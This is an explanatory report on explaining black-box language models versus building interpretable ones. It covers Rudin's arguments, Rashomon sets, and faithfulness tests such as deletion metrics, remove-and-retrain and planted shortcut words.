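# Explaining black-box language models or building interpretable ones: faithfulness, SHAP and Deep SHAP

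## Language models as black boxes, and two ways to understand one

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by estimating how probable each possible next fragment is, given everything written so far. Its developers set up a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the estimates fit a very large body of text, so the developers do not write the rules by hand. The finished model can answer questions, write software and sort documents, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it gave one output rather than another.

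People who want such reasons can either keep the network as it is and explain its behaviour afterwards, or build a different model whose workings a person can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for the second approach wherever decisions seriously affect people's lives. Most methods in the field nevertheless explain a model after training, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025). One of the best known is SHAP, which gives each input a score for its share in the output. Faithfulness is how well such an explanation matches what the network computes.

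### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are common words, word segments such as "ing" or "pre", and single characters. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, illustrate the reason for this mix with a short sentence about a grandmother's apple pie, which becomes 36 tokens when split into characters but only 7 when split into words. Splitting text into characters produces very long sequences, while splitting it into whole words requires a huge vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle words outside it. Word segments are a compromise between the two. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which holds about 128,000 entries in Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 in Gemma 3 27B, two openly available models that Serret (2026) uses as examples in *Understanding Transformers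 and Attention Mechanisms*.

A learned table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 in Llama 3 70B). The model also encodes the token's position, since otherwise word order would make no difference. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer changes them. A token's hidden state is its vector at any point between input and output.

Each layer has two main parts. A feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately, and attention carries information from one token to another. Attention works as follows:

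1. For the token it is updating, the layer computes a query vector. For every token in the context, it computes a key vector and a value vector.
2. It multiplies the query with each key, which gives one score per context token.
3. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This operation, the softmax, produces positive weights that sum to one.
4. It takes the average of the value vectors, using those weights.

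With three context tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. A weight of 0.67 is therefore a token's share of one average in one head of one layer, not its share of the final answer, because later layers mix and transform the result.

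After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by another learned table to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. To sort documents, developers can keep the rest of the network and replace the last table, so that the model produces one logit per category instead of one per token.

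### Two senses of "black box"

Each of these steps is understandable on its own, but people routinely call language models black boxes. Rudin says the phrase can mean either a function too complicated for any human to understand or one that its owner keeps secret. Her example of secrecy alone is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that the formula is fairly simple, but the company does not publish it. When a complicated model is public, analysts can see which inputs it uses and what form it has, so they can examine its parts. Outsiders may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret model.

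Many language models are black boxes in both senses, because they are secret and complex. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, distinguish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can inspect, from closed-weight models, and report that major developers keep the training data and methods of their flagship systems secret for commercial reasons. Publishing a model's parameters removes only part of the secrecy and doesn't make the model less complex. Parameter counts grew from 117 million in OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) to 1 trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025).

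In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Llama 3 70B needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 2,000 years to process a single token.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of trained networks compute. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls this work indispensable, but says it has so far produced partial explanations of processes simpler than the abilities that make the models interesting.

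### A complaint sorter, built two ways

Suppose a retailer receives thousands of written complaints and wants a program to file each one under billing, delivery or faulty goods. It has a stock of old complaints that staff have already labelled. One option is to have an algorithm search those examples for a short rule list, which might come out like this:

1. If the complaint contains "charged" or "refund", file it under billing.
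2. Otherwise, if it contains "courier", "parcel" or "late", file it under delivery.
3. Otherwise, file it under faulty goods.

The rules apply in order, so "the courier was late and I want a refund" goes to billing. A clerk can see why, and what to change if the message should have gone elsewhere. Rudin gives a real list of about this length, which the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida criminal records. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus a fixed penalty per rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

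That penalty constrains the model's form. A model is called interpretable when its designers have constrained its form so that people can follow, in some stated respect, how it reaches its output.

The retailer's other option is to train a large network on the same examples. The network may well correctly sort "my card shows the amount two times", which contains none of the listed words and which rule 3 would send to faulty goods. But nobody can say how it sorts complaints. So an analyst runs the network over many complaints, records where it files each one, and trains a rule list to reproduce those decisions. This rule list is a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model trained to imitate a black box. A surrogate is one kind of post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Other kinds score the words of the input, point to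 similar past cases, or have a second model write a justification in prose.

Even if both projects produced the same three rules, the rules would mean different things. The interpretable sorter files complaints by its rules, so anyone who reads them knows what will happen to the next complaint. In the other project the network does the filing, and the surrogate's rules describe its results only as far as the two agree. The interpretable list was fitted to labels that staff had given, whereas the analyst fitted the surrogate to the network's decisions, mistakes included, so it counts as an error if the surrogate correctly files a complaint that the network misfiles.

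### One case, the whole model, or the world

The analyst's rule list is a global explanation because it covers the sorter's behaviour in general. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as the sorter's decision to send one customer's complaint to the wrong desk.

Lipton describes a well-known local method, published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, that fits a separate, simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one input. For a complaint, the analyst could delete words at random, rerun the network on each shortened version, and fit a weighted sum to the changes in the billing logit. The weights apply only to that complaint and its near variants. "Refund" could weigh heavily in one message and hardly at all in another where the customer says she wants her kettle, not a refund. Lipton gives the same warning about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of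 an image that most affect a classifier's output, because changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

Interpretable models can also give local explanations, without approximation. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses applicants who meet any of several hundred conditions, such as having at least four bad past trades. The full model might run to pages, but an applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, because it is sufficient for refusal.

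All of these explanations describe a model, so even a correct one can mislead someone who takes it as an explanation of the world. The standard example comes from Caruana and colleagues (2015), which Lipton recounts. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The hospital records did show this pattern, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a correct statement about that model, but it would be dangerous as medical advice. Using the model to decide who gets urgent care would take away the treatment that had produced the pattern.

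### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds no consensus in the literature on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean, and identifies three positions. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others reverse the order and hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that not every interpretable model yields valid explanations. A third group uses the words as synonyms. Mumuni and Mumuni, who belong to this group, note a difference in meaning but use the words interchangeably, which they say is common practice.

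Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability often do so in much the same way as the retailer's two projects differ. Hohensinner and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property, the extent to which people can understand a model's internals directly, and explainability as an active process, often post hoc, that produces reasons people can understand. The distinction is less clear in research on language models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) divides its subject into mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings, and local explainability, which deals with single predictions. Both usually start from a network already trained without any constraint on its form, so a language-model paper with "interpretability" in its title is usually about explaining a black box.

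In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) adopted Rudin's distinction for convenience, which this report follows from here on. "Interpretable" describes models designed so that people can follow them. Explanations made after training are "post-hoc", including those from mechanistic interpretability, despite its name.

### Interpretable to whom, and how far

Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum, from models in which a person can understand how all the variables work together to models with a single light constraint, such as that the output must rise whenever one particular input rises. A model's size matters as much as its type. Lipton points out that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. If the retailer's list grew to 2,000 rules, a clerk could still trace one complaint through it but could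 no longer say what the sorter does in general. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares interpretable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees.

A model can also be easy to follow in one respect and hard in another. Besides simulatability, Lipton proposes decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the weights can be hard to interpret individually because they depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

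Interpretability also depends on the reader. A warehouse clerk can understand a rule that mentions a product code, but a customer can't. Zhong therefore defines interpretability relative to an observer, whose task and background knowledge determine what counts as understanding. Rudin adds that it depends on the domain, since using a small number of variables helps with a table of criminal records but makes little sense for the pixels of a photograph. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they mean. This matters for language models because a designer may make one layer of a network readable and leave the billions of parameters around it as opaque as before.

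## The argument for interpretable models over explained ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has built prediction models for hospitals, courts and an electricity company. Her paper, which circulated from 2018 and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, deals mainly with decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit. Rudin argues that people accept black boxes in these settings because they expect greater accuracy, but black boxes are usually no more accurate, and their post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. She also gives a mathematical reason to expect that many problems have an accurate interpretable model, even if nobody has found it yet. She concludes that organisations should try to build that model first and use a black box only if they fail.

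### Whether accuracy requires a black box

The idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is older than deep learning. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors, and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart on which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She also asks what comparison could have produced it, since comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would hardly be fair.

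Her main counterexample is COMPAS, the secret rearrest score, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule CORELS list described earlier needs only age, the number of prior offences and, optionally, sex. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two are similarly accurate, both for people who were arrested again and for people who were not. The CORELS algorithm found its list in under a minute.

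Using more factors creates more chances for error, because people type them in. If 1% of entries contain a mistake and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail.

However, the Broward County result is limited evidence that simple models can match complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and although it is secret, it is probably not complicated. The comparison shows that a public rule list can match a secret score, but not that it can match the best network anyone could train on the same records. For that stronger claim, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, which found standard and interpretable machine learning methods about equally accurate across many types of crime.

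A competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO in 2018 gives a more direct test. FICO released 23 facts about each borrower's credit history, along with whether the borrower had defaulted, and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare seven kinds of model on these data, using ten test sets:

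| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees, combined) | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees (many small trees, added up) | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Logistic regression (one weighted sum) | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

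Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between test sets. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. Roughly half the borrowers in the data defaulted, so guessing would give about 50%. Since such different models all score in the low seventies, the credit records probably don't contain enough information to do much better.

Rudin's interest in interpretability began with a 2007 project for the New York utility Con Edison. Her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came after power engineers read the simple models, noticed what looked wrong, and helped the team correct the data. In the 2026 AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*,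 she recalls that an early black box recommended repairs that made no sense, and says the simple models ended up much more accurate. She gives no figure for a black box retrained on the corrected data, so some of that gain may come from better data rather than the form of the model.

All of these examples use structured data, in which each row is a borrower, a defendant or a manhole and each column is a feature that people already understand, such as the number of prior offences. Rudin limits her claim to such data. She says the choice of algorithm does affect performance on images and recordings, which reach the algorithm as raw pixels and sound. People have already defined the features in a table, whereas a network that reads pixels or tokens must learn such features from the data. For images, Rudin makes only the weaker claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without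 losing accuracy, and her evidence is an early set of prototype networks.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, further limits the argument by claiming that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the problem is noisy, meaning that two cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, two borrowers may have the same credit record, but one then loses her job and defaults. No model can predict from their records which one will default, and added complexity mostly lets a model fit chance. In a problem without noise, such as recognizing whether a photograph contains a chair, the input determines the answer. Rudin puts vision and language in this group and says that enormously complex networks dominate them. Language models therefore fall outside the claim for which she has the most evidence.

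Rudin and Breiman disagree partly about what counts as a simple model. Breiman mostly had in mind linear models and trees built by CART, his 1984 algorithm, which chooses one split at a time and never checks whether a better tree of the same size exists. Rudin includes any model that fits on a page, such as a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. An additive model can let the predicted risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which she considers more realistic than the constant rate of change a linear model requires.

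Breiman heard a similar objection at the time from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley described an interpretable scorecard that had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman called this result an exception, but Rudin says such results are the norm. The other main cases described above come from Rudin's own projects, though she and her colleagues also cite other groups' results on tabular data, the earliest from 1993.

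The strength of her claim has varied. In the 2019 paper, she denies only that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. In Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, an interview, she says there is no evidence of one in high-stakes settings, and that her interpretable models did at least as well as black boxes in applications including mammography and heart monitoring. INFORMS (2026) reports a milder version from her keynote at its analytics conference in April, that the supposed trade-off is often wrong. The milder version fits the evidence better, because her theory concerns only noise in the data, and the data behind an important decision are not always noisy.

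Interpretable models also take more work. Finding the best short rule list or the best small set of whole-number scores is computationally hard in the worst case, and experts have to decide what would make the model readable in their field. Rudin accepts this, and adds that many organisations don't have analysts who could do this work. But she argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

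### Whether explanations must be wrong

If an explanation reproduced a black box exactly, it would be the same model in a form that people can follow, and an organisation could use it instead of the black box. Rudin concludes that any explanation people still need alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere.

Rudin's reasoning holds for surrogates, such as the rule list that imitated the retailer's network, and these are what she means by explanations. It doesn't hold for every statement about a model, because a statement can be true without being complete. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Anyone who can run the model can check this by rerunning it with the lower debt. The statement may be exactly right, but it covers only one applicant and one change, so the lender still needs the model. Rudin should therefore conclude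 that explanations are wrong or incomplete.

Rudin argues that such statements, known as counterfactual explanations, leave out too much even when they are true. An applicant might qualify either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Only she knows which would be easier, so the lender may well tell her about the harder one.

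She makes a similar complaint about saliency maps. For one photograph of a Siberian husky, the map highlighting evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the map highlighting evidence for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show where the relevant information is, but neither shows how the network uses it, so they can't explain why the network chose "husky" over "transverse flute". Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

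Some philosophers go further and defend explanations that are strictly false. Scientists often use idealisations, deliberate distortions that make a theory easier to use. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, yet it predicts how the pressure of an ordinary gas changes with its volume and temperature. Fleisher (2022) uses this idea to defend post-hoc explanation in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. The conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that the aim should be to put the people concerned in a position to understand why a system made a particular decision. A surrogate can do that, "when things go well", because it is an idealised representation of the black box. *SIDEs* (2024) makes the same defence in direct reply to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, arguing that science has not historically required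 strict fidelity to the truth.

The same paper describes an idealisation that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The gas law is also false, but engineers know roughly when it fails, mainly at high pressure and close to the point where a gas condenses. The Dutch assumption distorted the answer to the question people most wanted the model to settle, which was who was responsible for the pollution.

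A surrogate could resemble either case, and its average agreement with the black box doesn't show which. Rudin has a strong reply, which is that if 10% of explanations are wrong, a user can't tell whether hers is one of them. The average may also overstate agreement on the cases that matter. Suppose the surrogate matches the retailer's network on 900 of 1,000 complaints, and customers dispute 150 of the 1,000. Disputed complaints are often unusual, so they might include 60 of the 100 mismatches. The surrogate would then be wrong about 40% of the disputed decisions.

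An analyst with access to both the original model and its surrogate can run them on a disputed complaint and see whether they send it to the same desk. If they don't, the surrogate's reasons don't apply. A customer who receives only the explanation can't check this. Even when the models agree, they may have chosen the desk for different reasons. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and her example is a surrogate for COMPAS that used race, although COMPAS itself may not.

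Idealisation is therefore a good defence when people know where an explanation breaks down and don't need it there. An engineer looking for faults in a network can often work with an idealised explanation, since she will test whatever it suggests. Rudin herself mentions a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine and had no medical meaning. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. An explanation that is only probably right is less useful to a defendant who wants to contest a risk score.

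Some of Rudin's objections apply even when an explanation is correct. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to factor that in themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the formula, they would see that the factor is missing and could decide how much to adjust the score. An explanation of why one defendant scored 7 might not mention the seriousness of the crime, because it would list only the factors that the model used.

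Demichelis (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that people never have complete and unambiguous access to the information in an algorithm, so they can hope only for partial interpretations. That is plausible for a large neural network but much less plausible for the CORELS list, because its three rules are the entire computation. The argument is a reason to expect little from explanations of black boxes, which Rudin would accept, but it is not a reason to prefer a black box where a short list would do.

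### The argument from many good models

Simple models did well on FICO's data but might not on other problems. Rudin answers this doubt with what Breiman named the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crime in different ways. Many datasets allow a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate. If there are enough of them, she argues, at least one is probably interpretable.

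Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. They start with a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and find the one with the lowest error on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* in the class that satisfies

error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + θ,

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. Applied loosely to the FICO test results, a tolerance of two percentage points would admit every model in the table except the random forest.

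Their central theorem gives conditions under which this set must contain simpler models. On a map of all the complex models, those that give similar outputs lie close together, and dots mark those that also belong to a simpler class. If no accurate model is more than 1 km from a dot, and the region of accurate models is wide enough to hold a circle with a radius of 1 km, then the dot nearest the circle's centre must lie in that region. If four such circles fit without overlapping, the region holds at least four dots. In a long, thin region, the nearest dot could lie outside. The theorem also needs an error measure that changes only slightly when a model's outputs change slightly.

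The authors illustrate the effect of size with a random draw. In their example, 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly as good as the best, and 526 of the 100,000 are drawn at random to serve as the simple class. Given enough training data, there is at least a 99% probability that the best of the 526 will perform close to the best of the 100,000. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the same guarantee requires drawing 5,156.

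This proves that a simpler accurate model exists if the conditions hold, but Semenova and colleagues say that most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice. They also call the random draw artificial. People select interpretable models for being short or familiar, so these models are not a random sample of all models and could all lie far from the region of accurate ones. In the theorem, "simpler" means that the model comes from a smaller or less flexible class, not that people can read it. A class of somewhat smaller neural networks could qualify even if no one could understand them.

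The evidence that the conditions often hold is indirect. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, recommends a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. However, the survey lists logistic regression among the algorithms to try. If logistic regression does as well as the others, the analyst already has a fairly simple model and hardly needs the theorem. Semenova and colleagues also fitted decision trees or polynomials to 52 public datasets. As they allowed more complex models, the lowest error fell at first and then stayed roughly constant in every case.

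Rudin and colleagues give noise as one reason this happens so often. When outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from one sample to the next, and complex models do well on the training data but worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. In 2023, Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues proved the link between noise and large Rashomon sets for specific cases. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, and whether it extends to language is still an open question.

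For tabular data, researchers can often search for accurate simple models directly instead of relying on the probabilistic argument. The TreeFARMS algorithm finds every small decision tree whose error plus a penalty for size is below a threshold. One run on the COMPAS data found 1,365 such trees. Users can browse the trees and pick one that meets other requirements, for example that the predicted risk never falls when the number of prior offences rises.

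Having so many equally accurate models is also a problem, because they can give different reasons. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column of the FICO data at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive risk model by 1%. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit the borrower had used raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but barely changed that of the additive model. A rejected borrower could therefore hear a different reason from each lender, and each reason could be faithful to that lender's model. Rudin considers this freedom an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, though she notes that other researchers in the field disagree. Borrowers may also dislike leaving that choice to the lender.

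### Two policy proposals, and language models

Rudin proposes two regulations. The stricter one would bar organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She warns that applying the stricter rule too broadly could discourage companies from doing work that benefits society.

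The strict rule would clearly cover a lender that fed a table like FICO's to a large language model, since a seven-leaf tree might predict as well. The case for the rule is much weaker when the input is free text and nobody has an interpretable model of comparable accuracy. Rudin told Gulan that researchers don't even have a definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT, and compared how these systems process information to blending it into a smoothie. In August 2026 she told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable" and called the problem an important direction for future work.

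In the same interview, she accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can check and correct the output. Her example of the second is software that outlines organs in medical images for a specialist to fix. By that standard, a language model that drafts replies for a clerk to read before sending would be acceptable, but one that decides on its own which complaints deserve a refund would be harder to justify.

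*Understanding Large Language Models* groups Rudin with critics who want smaller, more interpretable models instead of ever larger ones. It calls their argument significant but defends trying to understand the large models that already exist. Other researchers are trying to build the alternative that Rudin says nobody knows how to define. One example is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which cites her 2019 paper and the work on Rashomon sets.

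## What makes an explanation faithful

Rudin claims that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, but testing this requires a way to tell whether an explanation is wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the retailer's network sends a complaint to the billing desk and a highlighting tool marks the word "refund". This explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on a pound sign elsewhere in the message. Highlighting the pound sign would then be faithful, though a clerk might think it was a mistake.

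Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. Developers can train a text generator on human-written explanations so that it justifies each of a classifier's decisions. The training makes the justifications resemble human ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who uses a risk score, because the judge will believe it.

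Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness. A person who could tell by reading that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't reflect how the model worked.

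In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured both qualities on the same models, using seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. On movie reviews, attention weights matched the human marks better than scores from LIME, the local linear method described earlier. The match was 0.42 for attention, 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores, where 1 is perfect. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.13 for attention, so by this measure LIME was the better guide to what the model relied on.

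### Same predictions, different reasons

A surrogate can match a black box's outputs while calculating them differently, so high fidelity (close agreement between their outputs) doesn't make it faithful. Rudin gives the example of a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that race correlates with age and criminal history in all her datasets. A linear model could therefore use race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

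A made-up score shows how this can happen. Suppose the score depends only on age, and is 10 at age 20 and 4 at ages 30 and 40. In the data, everyone in group A is 20 or 40 and everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who can't see the formula fits a linear model and gets

score = 13 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for members of group A.

The linear model reproduces every score in the data exactly. The 3 points it adds for group A make up for the bend in the age curve, which a straight line can't follow. But if the analyst moves a 30-year-old from group B to group A, the linear model predicts a rise from 4 to 7, while the real score stays at 4.

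Rudin shows that ProPublica's inference was unsafe, but not that COMPAS ignores race, and outsiders can't check whether it does. Even a model that ignores race can give one group higher scores on average, for example because it uses criminal history. Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that fidelity measures faithfulness only on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The made-up score violates that assumption. Comparing predictions can therefore show that a surrogate is bad, but not that it is good. Most other tests change the input or the model and check whether the result fits the explanation.

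### Deleting the important words

DeYoung and colleagues use two measures. Both start from the words that an explanation picks out and the probability that the model gives its predicted label:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the probability with the full text minus the probability without the chosen words. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability with the full text minus the probability with only the chosen words. Lower is better.

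Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.90 that a complaint belongs to billing, and the explanation picks out "charged" and "refund". Without those words the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only those words it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. The explanation does well on both measures because the probability falls by most of its value when the two words are removed, but only slightly when everything else is.

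Many methods score every word instead of picking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues select the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They do the same with random scores, because the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the explanation. On movie reviews, LIME's sufficiency was 0.09, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

Deletion can miss a word that the network used. If either "charged" or "refund" is enough for the network to predict billing, deleting only "refund" leaves the probability at 0.90, so an explanation that names only "refund" gets a comprehensiveness of zero. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of problem to another assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently.

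Deletion also produces fragments unlike anything in the training data. In one reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.08, meaning the model was more confident with a few words than with the whole passage. The measure can't show whether the rest of the passage supported a different answer or the model behaves erratically on fragments.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Their test, remove-and-retrain, works on image classifiers:

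1. Use the explanation method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, such as 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen pixels. A good explanation method should cause a larger fall in accuracy than the random choice.

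A network that scored 76.7% on the photo collection ImageNet fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks retrained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input and not from missing information. Three common methods based on gradients (how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel) did no better than random choice in this test. Two methods that combined many noisy estimates did much better.

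With this fix, the test examines a different network. If "charged" and "refund" nearly always occur together, the original network might rely only on "refund". A new network trained and tested without that word can learn to use "charged" and be just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly identified "refund" would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that inputs can be redundant, and they recommend removing several different shares of the inputs to see at what point accuracy drops.

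Deep SHAP, the fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, did badly on this test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). On small images, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. But in the same study, smoothing another method's maps was enough to improve its result, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test persistently favours blurry maps. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so part of Deep SHAP's poor result may come from the test.

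### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model relies on by teaching it a rule themselves. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers:

1. Choose a shortcut. In the simplest case, one of two invented words always gives away the label. In a harder case both words appear, and their order decides it.
2. Insert the words into copies of real examples, relabel the copies by the rule, and add them to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
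3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and check that they do about equally well on ordinary text.
4. Test both on examples that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get nearly everything right and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Run each explanation method on the first model and rank the words by score.
6. Count how many of the planted words come top.

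The check in step 4 worked. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, and those trained on the original data got 50%. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and BERT is a transformer from 2018.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
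|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input worked perfectly on the LSTM's single word but failed on BERT's. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input, and changing the baseline more than doubled its score on BERT. The simplest method, the size of the gradient, was the best for BERT, though some researchers had dismissed it because it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. A method that works on one model therefore may not work on another.

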